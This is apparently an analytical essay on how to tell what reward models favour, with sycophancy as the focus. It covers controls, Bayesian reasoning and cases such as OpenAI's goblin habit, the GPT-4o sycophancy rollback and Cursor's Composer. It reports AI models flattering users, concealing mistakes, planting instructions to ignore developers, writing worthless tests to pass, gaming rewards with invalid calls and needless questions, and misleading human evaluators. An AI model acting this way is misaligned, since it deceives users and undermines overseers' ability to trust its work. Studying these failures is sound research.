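Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why such failures can survive ordinary training. Suppose users are wrong in 2% of training prompts, and each answer earns a reward between 0 and 1. A policy that always sides with the user then loses at most 0.02 in average reward, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave it in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible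 result. Their guarantee requires a reliable reward in those situations, so it wouldn't help if the reward model favoured agreement there.

### Comparing rewards on a competent learner

Comparing two rewards can mislead when the policy is too weak to benefit from the better one. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated robot tasks. They saved a partly trained policy, made a copy for each candidate reward, trained the copies briefly and scored them all by the same measure of success. Because the copies shared the same earlier training, it could not explain the differences between them.

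Early in training, the ranking of the rewards was either unstable or led by one that gave frequent points for partial progress. Later, a different reward consistently ranked first. A reward for completing the task gives little guidance to a policy that never completes it, so an early comparison could reject a reward that would work well later.

When Wu and colleagues used the task-completion reward from the start on the FrankaCabinet task, average peak success was 0.215 and average final success was 0.022. When they began with the reward for partial progress and then switched, the averages were 0.389 and 0.163. Doubling the length of that first phase gave only 0.233 and 0.089. Each average comes from eight runs whose results varied widely, and the researchers don't claim that one schedule is best for every task.

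These rewards were computer code for controlling robots, not networks trained on human preferences, but the same design would suit a test for sycophancy. Suppose one reward model favours correcting users and another favours agreeing with them, but the policy hasn't learned the relevant facts. Neither reward model can train it to correct users reliably, so the two trained policies may look alike. Researchers could repeat the comparison from several saved copies of the policy and rely on it only where the policy can answer the questions and repeated runs give the same winner.

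### Consistent and random errors

If a system keeps making the same mistake, it is tempting to infer that the system favours that mistake, while scattered errors look more like a lack of ability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by asking models the same question many times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

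On a question marked right or wrong, a model that answers correctly with probability q has an average squared error of 1 − q, a squared bias of (1 − q)² and a variance of q(1 − q). Variance's share of the error is therefore q. A model that is right 40% of the time on every question has an error-incoherence of 0.4. A model that is always right on 40% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of zero.

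Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions took longer, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer and shorter attempts had similar accuracy.

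The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a function, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The paper's abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, while Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" in their online summary.

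Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a disposition. The smaller networks in the imitation experiment had more bias because they were worse at the task, and nothing suggests that they had a different goal. The formula for right-or-wrong questions supports this objection, since it gives an error-incoherence of zero both to a model that never knows the answer and to one that always hides it.

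The measure can also make a learned preference look random. In the earlier example, training on a reward for agreement raised the share of agreeing answers from 2% to about 13%. If every prompt has that 13% chance of an agreeing answer, variance accounts for 87% of the error, even though the reward caused most of the error. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy's answers varied, so a real preference may appear only as a change in how often the policy gives certain answers.

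A large share of variance is not always reassuring either. RobertM imagines a very capable model with little variance and even less bias, which would count as highly incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about future systems. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player could also score as incoherent. A member of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety.

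The finding about longer reasoning is better supported, but its cause remains uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. That would be a property of the questions, and comparing attempts at the same question would not remove it. Hägele and colleagues also found that error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one model when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, which is evidence against length itself as the cause.

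The biggest limitation for research on reward models is that these tasks had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the policy's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what developers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks. A reward model that favours agreement would produce this second kind, so their results provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

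### Controls for the reward model

The simplest control is to ask the same question without the user's opinion. Researchers give the reward model a correct and an incorrect answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and check which scores higher. They then add to the question the user's belief that the capital is Sydney and score the same answers again. If the higher score moves from Canberra to Sydney, ignorance of the fact alone can't explain the change.

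The reward model could still be using the user's statement as evidence. Suppose its scores reflect a 70% probability that Canberra is right and 30% that Sydney is, and users are right about such questions 80% of the time. A user who says Sydney changes the odds from 7 to 3 in favour of Canberra to 12 to 7 in favour of Sydney, so a reward model that scored answers only on accuracy would prefer Sydney. If the probability of Canberra had started at 99%, it would fall only to 96%. The test is therefore most informative on questions where the model ranks the right answer first by a wide margin, in several wordings.

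In another version, the user's opinion is worthless as evidence, as in "I tossed a coin and I'm going with Sydney." If the model favours agreement because users are usually right, this opinion should have little effect on the scores, whereas a preference for agreement itself could still raise the score for Sydney. Little or no change would favour the first explanation. A higher score for Sydney would be harder to interpret, because the model might fail to treat a coin toss as uninformative.

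Researchers need to control for style separately. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones, each in several styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. Researchers can then compare answers in the same style, or give either the correct or the wrong answer the more attractive style. The table shows invented accuracy figures for four kinds of reward model.

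| Reward model | Both answers in the same style | Wrong answer has the favoured style | Right answer has the favoured style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises errors, ignores style | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recognises errors, favours a style | 90% | 40% | 99% |
| Can't recognise errors, ignores style | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Can't recognise errors, favours a style | 50% | 10% | 90% |

Accuracy on answers in the same style measures whether the model can recognise errors. The difference between the last two columns measures its preference for a style. An overall average would hide that preference, because the last two models both average 50% but only one of them prefers a style.

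The same design can test whether a reward model favours agreement if researchers replace the styles with users who state no view, support the wrong answer or support the right one. The bottom row then becomes ambiguous, because a reward model that can't recognise errors might follow the user's opinion either because it favours agreement or because it has no better information. The second row is more informative, since a model that recognises the error when the user states no view has less reason to rely on the user's opinion.

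Researchers could also supply the missing knowledge. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test that nobody had yet run, which is to repeat important information immediately before a model makes its decision. If its behaviour improves, the model had probably lost track of the information. For a reward model, researchers could add a reliable reference to the prompt stating that Canberra is Australia's capital. If the model still prefers the answer that agrees with the user, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. The reference text should be identical for both answers so that its style can't favour one.

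### Controls for the policy

A policy's abilities need separate tests, because recognising a good answer is different from producing one. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested a language model that could identify correct routes through a network almost perfectly but never produced one. To find out whether a policy can correct a false belief, researchers should have it write the answer.

Evaluators can start by asking the question without the user's opinion and sampling many answers. Suppose the policy names Australia's capital correctly in 95 of 100 answers when the user gives no view, but in only 20 of 100 when the user insists on Sydney. The policy can clearly answer correctly, and the user's statement affects whether it does. If it is right in only 20 of 100 answers in both cases, the test shows no sign of sycophancy.

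A small sample can miss a rare ability. If none of 1,000 independent answers contains a correction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Researchers can also tell the policy to point out any mistake in the user's message. A correct response shows that it can do so, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because different instructions might have worked.

Averaging several answers to the same question helps to separate random errors from consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a policy's individual answers are often wrong but their average favours the right one, many of its errors are random. If the average favours the wrong answer, the policy may not know the right one or may be following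 the user's opinion. Testing the same question without that opinion can help to show which.

Researchers should run these checks both before and after training on the reward model. A policy that could already correct users may still learn slowly if the reward model's scores vary too little. If a policy gains that ability during training, it might correct users more often even if the reward model never favoured corrections.

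### Weighing three hypotheses

Suppose a policy agrees with mistaken users more often after training on a reward model, and researchers consider three explanations equally likely. The reward model may reward agreement, it may reward warmth, or it may be unable to judge correctness and so favour the user's answer. The researchers then run two tests. The first compares the scores of agreeing and disagreeing answers written in the same tone. The second checks whether agreement still raises the score on questions where the reward model has shown that it can identify the correct answer.

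The next table gives the probability of each positive result under each hypothesis. The numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence combines.

| Result | Rewards agreement | Rewards warmth | Can't judge, trusts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy agrees more after training | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Agreement raises the score with tone held fixed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The effect persists where the reward model knows the answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

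Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the three products so that they add up to 100%. After the first result, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.8. Dividing each of these numbers by their sum, 2.4, gives 38%, 29% and 33%.

| Evidence so far | Rewards agreement | Rewards warmth | Can't judge, trusts the user |
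|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Behaviour | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| Behaviour and fixed tone | 51% | 9% | 40% |
| All three results | 81% | 5% | 14% |

The policy's behaviour changed the probabilities least because all three hypotheses predicted it. The result was only 1.3 times as likely under the agreement hypothesis as under warmth, and 1.1 times as likely as under trust. Holding tone fixed counted heavily against warmth, because that result was 4.5 times as likely under agreement. It hardly affected the comparison between agreement and trust, because a reward model that relies on the user would also favour agreeing answers in any tone. The check on what the reward model knows separated those two hypotheses.

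The order of the tests doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers had started with the two tests of the scores, those alone would have given the agreement explanation a probability of 79%, and the behavioural evidence would then have raised it to 81%. A larger sample of the policy's answers would hardly help, because all three explanations would remain possible even if the researchers were certain that agreement had risen.

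Finding no increase in agreement would have been more informative. Under the invented numbers, the probability of this result is 0.1 if the reward model rewards agreement, 0.3 if it rewards warmth and 0.2 if it trusts the user. The three hypotheses would then have probabilities of 17%, 50% and 33%. But this assumes that the reference model agreed and disagreed often enough for an increase to show.

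The result also depends on how well the researchers established which questions the reward model could answer reliably. Suppose they included many questions that it had answered correctly by chance. Under the trust explanation, the probability of seeing the effect might then be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The final probabilities would be 67% for agreement, 4% for warmth and 29% for trust, so the weaker control would double the probability that the problem was one of ability.

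Multiplying the numbers assumes that the results are independent under each hypothesis. That may be false for the two tests of the scores. If the reward model rewards warmth but agreement still raised the score with tone supposedly fixed, the agreeing answers were probably warmer in some way the researchers missed. The same answers could easily mislead them again. If that raised the chance of the third result under the warmth hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.8, warmth would end at 12% instead of 5%, and agreement at 75%. Using newly written answers for the last test would reduce this risk.

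## Observations of deployed systems

Developers sometimes notice an odd habit in a deployed assistant and search its training for the cause. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, these investigations concern full-size commercial systems and their real users. But nobody planned them as experiments, and several parts of training usually changed at once. Only the developer can inspect the reward signals, which are the scores used in reinforcement learning and may come from a reward model, a fixed rule or users' ratings. Everyone else has to judge the developer's explanation from what the developer publishes.

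### Goblins and gremlins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

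The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found it concentrated among people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI reasonably points out that the word would have spread more evenly if the model had picked up a general internet trend. But the concentration doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy instructions might have led the model to mention goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI made three further comparisons, each relevant to a different alternative explanation.

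### What each comparison tested

OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with either word higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Differences in what users asked about can't explain this result, since the comparison was between answers to the same task.

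Chance is also an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent, a reward with an even chance of favouring creature words in each would do so in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. A chance result is more likely if OpenAI compared many reward signals and reported the strongest. Among 20 such signals, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one matched this result. But the reported signal belonged to the personality in which the goblins were concentrated, which makes a coincidence less likely.

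The paired scores don't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could test this by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little fault in your code", or with an equally playful phrase that doesn't mention a creature, and scoring the answers again. The distinction may not matter much for predicting goblins, but it would matter for fixing the problem, because a reward that favours whimsy in general would encourage some other tic after the goblins were removed.

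The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so goblins in other conversations might have had a separate cause. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the instructions, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

The parallel growth fits that conclusion. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds in every setting, the word's rate can double from 1% to 2% in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.02% in another. But a separate cause affecting all conversations would produce the same pattern, so the argument for transfer depends on the paired scores, which pointed to the Nerdy reward more than to the others.

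The third comparison concerned GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A reward still in use might have been producing these mentions. OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The model could therefore have learned the habit by imitation. OpenAI doesn't give the number of such examples or the number it would have expected in ordinary text, so the search doesn't show how much of the habit came from them.

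### What would make the case stronger

The percentage of datasets with a higher score doesn't show how much higher the scores were. An average advantage of 0.01 points counts the same as one of 2 points. Others could check whether the reward was strong enough to produce a 175% rise in a rare word's use if they knew the size of the advantage and the value of β. Under the formula for the trained policy, the word becomes 2.75 times as common when its advantage is about equal to β. A much smaller advantage would mean that something else contributed.

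Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

OpenAI also hasn't published a controlled retraining that compares the original Nerdy reward with a version that ignores creature words. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparable, smaller experiment. The researchers scored each answer with two judges that had different traits, and split the reward into the average of the two scores and half the difference between them. If the judges gave 6 and 5, the parts would be 5.5 and 0.5, which add up to the first judge's score. Training on the whole reward passed the first judge's trait to the policy, but training on the average alone did not in either of the two settings where they tried it.

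The part of the reward that carried the trait accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in scores. A slight preference for goblins could therefore have been enough to spread them, even if it was hard to see among everything else the Nerdy reward measured. But in one setting, the transfer disappeared when the researchers expressed the same preference in different words.

No outside group has repeated OpenAI's investigation, which would require its models and rewards. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the narrower claim that a goblin habit learned under one set of instructions spreads to others. They fine-tuned small models to mention goblins under various instructions, including the opening line of the Nerdy prompt. A model trained with that line mentioned goblins at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher when given the line than when given other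 instructions, so the habit mostly did not spread.

The result changed when the model had already learned to mention goblins without special instructions. Without that earlier training, goblins appeared in an average of 0.4% of answers given under other instructions, across three sets of training instructions. With it, the figure was 68.0%, compared with 46.4% after the earlier training alone. Training under a narrow persona spread the habit widely when the model's ordinary behaviour already included it. This fits OpenAI's account if creature words had entered the general training data by then, but it makes immediate transfer from the Nerdy reward look less automatic.

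These models learned from written examples, while OpenAI's account concerns reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a flaw that let a model pass by writing its own worthless test. The model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of answers under the training instructions and 53.6% under instructions that prohibited it. Behaviour rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread to others. The training prompt simply asked for correct code from an expert programmer, which is probably closer to a model's usual role than a nerdy persona.

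### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

These changes provide limited evidence about the reward. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was no longer available, but the model had not been retrained, so the drop shows the effect of the instructions. If later models mention fewer goblins, either the new reward or the filtered data could be responsible. The instruction in Codex also hides any remaining tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI published a command that removes this instruction, so outsiders can count goblins with and without it, but they can't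 score the answers with the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could keep the habit of mentioning goblins going. A reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the habit again by imitation. This explains how the habit grows once it has appeared, but not why the playful answers contained goblins. OpenAI says the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1.

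Reusing a model's answers as training data also makes it harder to choose the right reference model when inferring a reward. Suppose a reward raises the share of answers with goblins from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the developer fine-tunes the next model on a sample of the resulting answers. The new model would start reinforcement learning at about 0.3% and stay there even if its own reward gave goblins no advantage. An outsider who compared it with a model not trained on those answers would find goblins three times as common. With β = 0.5, they would infer an implicit reward of about 0.55 points for goblins, although the current reward model gives them no advantage.

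Comparing the new model just before and after reinforcement learning would correctly show the effect of its current reward, but would miss the older reward that started the habit. An investigator therefore needs to know which models generated the training data and which rewards shaped those models. Companies rarely publish this information.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The second case involves a more harmful behaviour, but weaker evidence about its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

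According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update generally did well in the company's standard tests, and it also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

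Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details about those tests in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions. In A/B tests of the best few, users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and created a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The disagreement matters because the public complaints could not have influenced testers who noticed the behaviour before release.

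OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This sequence is good evidence that something in the update increased sycophancy, but it doesn't show which change was responsible, because the company withdrew them all together.

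### How far the thumbs signal explains it

OpenAI blamed user feedback more directly in its initial statement than in its longer, more cautious account. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the initial statement, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part" once they were combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The account adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

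Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams found the cause and that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an experiment that would justify this confidence. The initial statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, while the later one calls the signal an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way, but an outsider can't tell whether the update introduced the signal or increased its influence.

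OpenAI's explanation contains two claims, that user feedback favoured agreement and that the primary reward lost influence. The second could be true without the first. Suppose the primary reward scores an agreeing answer 1 point lower than a correction, and training uses a weighted average of this score and user feedback. The reference model agrees in 20% of its answers, and β = 0.5. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training.

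| User feedback's view of agreement | Feedback has 20% of the weight | Feedback has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it 2 points higher | 10% | 27% |
| Scores it the same as a correction | 5% | 7% |

Giving feedback more weight increases agreement in both rows, but in the bottom row only because the primary reward counts for less. A rise in sycophancy after the update is therefore weak evidence that the thumbs signal rewarded sycophancy, though the size of the rise could help distinguish the two cases if the weights were known. OpenAI could test this directly by using the thumbs signal to score agreeing and correcting answers to the same prompts, a method it later used for creature words. Controlled studies of how people rate sycophantic answers are relevant, but don't show what OpenAI's signal rewarded.

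Another possible explanation is that OpenAI chose HH from several candidates. Even if no reward signal had changed, the candidates would have differed somewhat in how much they agreed with users. If users in the A/B tests liked agreement, choosing the most popular candidate would favour the more sycophantic ones, much as best-of-n favours answers with high scores. User approval would still have contributed, but through OpenAI's choice of which model to release rather than through the training reward. Training several models with the new signal and several without it would show how much the signal and the selection each contributed, provided that OpenAI measured sycophancy in all of them before choosing one.

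Some of the sycophancy came before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the April update introduced the thumbs signal, that signal can't have caused the sycophancy already present in March. A fair test would therefore compare HH with GG on the same prompts, but OpenAI hasn't published the sycophancy rates needed for that comparison.

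### Behaviours traced to reward rules

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from people using the product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they collect users' responses, update the model and test it, a cycle that can produce a new release about every five hours. They traced two unwanted behaviours to particular reward rules.

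Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. The training process originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and the model began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training lowers the probability of a valid attempt that fails, but discarding an invalid call leaves its probability unchanged, so invalid calls gradually make up a larger share of what the model does on hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues fixed the rule by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

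They say that Composer did this deliberately, which goes further than their evidence. A model may also produce more broken calls on hard tasks because it is less able to write correct ones there. Penalising broken calls could reduce them in either case, by removing an incentive or by teaching the model to write better calls. Asking Composer to make the same tool call outside a difficult task is one way to check its ability, which would help to separate the two explanations.

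The other behaviour was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead of writing code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and its rate of editing fell steeply when left unchecked. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing.

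This is stronger causal evidence than the GPT-4o case, because the developers could read the incentive in the rule and then changed that rule. They publish a chart of the editing rate over time, but no comparison with a copy that continued training under the old rule. Users, their requests and the model's other abilities may all have changed in the meantime. The overall improvements they report for Composer 1.5, including 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, don't isolate the effect of either correction. Both corrections concern written rules for handling data or edits. A learned reward model has no such rule to read, so tracing a behaviour to it requires the kind of paired scoring that OpenAI used for goblins.

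### What developers choose to publish

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour during training and testing. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol summarised its own unfinished work and included instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI judged that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*. In another, an unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries, including an instruction to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain this, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The press accounts don't give enough detail about the rewards to assess either judgement.

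Publishing a case in which no reward explained the behaviour is useful because successful explanations are otherwise more likely to be published. If a company investigates ten strange habits, traces two to rewards and publishes only those two, readers will overestimate how often rewards are responsible. OpenAI's new framework for these reports lets it publish before establishing a cause, which should reduce this bias. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* quotes the company's view that decisions about AI development need evidence "that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

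Public attention also influences which cases are reported. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after widespread complaints. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post about the goblin instruction that the academic Ethan Mollick wrote the day before OpenAI published its account. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, but a slight increase in agreement with mistaken users might attract no complaints.

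## Human ratings, complaints and considered judgements

Besides collecting complaints, developers count thumbs-up clicks, track which users return, ask people to rate answers and invite experts to try the assistant. These reactions mainly show whether the assistant behaves as people want. If developers trained it with a reward model, the reactions are also evidence of whether that model's values match people's, but they show only indirectly what those values are.

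If users dislike an assistant because it flatters them, the flattery may come from the reference model rather than the reward model. Scoring controlled pairs of answers with the reward model is a better way to find out what it favours. People's reactions can then show whether they want those qualities.

### What each reaction captures

| Reaction | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
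| Quick choice between two answers | Which answer looks better at first | Errors that take time or knowledge to find |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | How a real user with a real need felt | Everyone who doesn't click |
| Continued use | Whether people think the assistant is worth returning to | Why they return, which may be habit or dependence |
| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Problems that users don't notice or don't mind |
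| Expert review | Subtle faults and departures from a written standard | The range of ordinary users' needs and tastes |
| Judgement after learning the facts or consequences | Whether people stand by their first reaction | Cases where nobody learns the outcome |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can exaggerate how much people like something. Suppose an assistant flatters 1,000 users, of whom 600 like it and 400 don't. If 4% of the first group click thumbs-up and 1% of the second click thumbs-down, the developer receives 24 approvals and 4 objections. That looks like 86% approval, when the true figure is 60%. Clicks are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, if the same kinds of people rate both.

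Another problem with complaints is that people can only object to faults they notice. According to *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

The reactions can also conflict. Before the GPT-4o update, users in OpenAI's tests liked a version that some expert testers thought was slightly off. A conflict like this could mean that the answers are less appealing when people examine them more closely, or only that experts and users have different tastes. More votes from either group wouldn't show which explanation is right.

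### When raters share the reward model's mistakes

Developers often check a trained policy by asking people to rate its answers. This check is circular if the raters make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the preference data.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong both before and after training, and labellers can't spot the error when a wrong answer is well argued. A reward model trained on their labels gives well-argued answers higher scores, and training the policy against it raises the share of wrong answers that are well argued from 30% to 60%. New raters with the same weakness accept every correct answer and every well-argued wrong one, so their approval rises from 65% to 80%. The developer sees the reward go up and the new raters apparently confirm the improvement, although the policy is no more accurate.

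In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a policy built from Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators received the story and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the second, a policy wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own tests.

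The researchers trained the reading policy separately on two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they instead used a written rule, which rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how people's judgements changed after training.

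| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance after the policy was trained. They used the full three minutes both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming policy wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen in training.

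The 35 people who judged the reading task came from the freelancing site Upwork, so their votes and judgements had not trained the reward models. They were still misled, so recruiting new raters is not enough to make a check independent. The new raters also need time or information that the original labellers lacked.

The programming results show that a circular check can go badly wrong. The rule based on two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those judgements. A developer who picked the reward that agreed best with human ratings would therefore have chosen the faulty rule over a reward for actual correctness.

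### A dispute about the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The reward models never received the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was true. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened stories, and it judged that about 87% didn't contain enough information to answer the questions.

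The result is weak evidence that either reward model valued persuasion over accuracy, because neither model could determine what was true and the policy usually couldn't find the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, had the policy reason before answering and revised the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose above 70% along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. The full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while the original fall in accuracy also depended on using the older model or on having the policy answer before reasoning.

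In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

The critique is convincing about the training, so the figures in the table are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It has less bearing on the evaluators, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. People given three minutes and a long story accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were better, regardless of how the policy had learned to write them.

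### Choosing between flattery and correction

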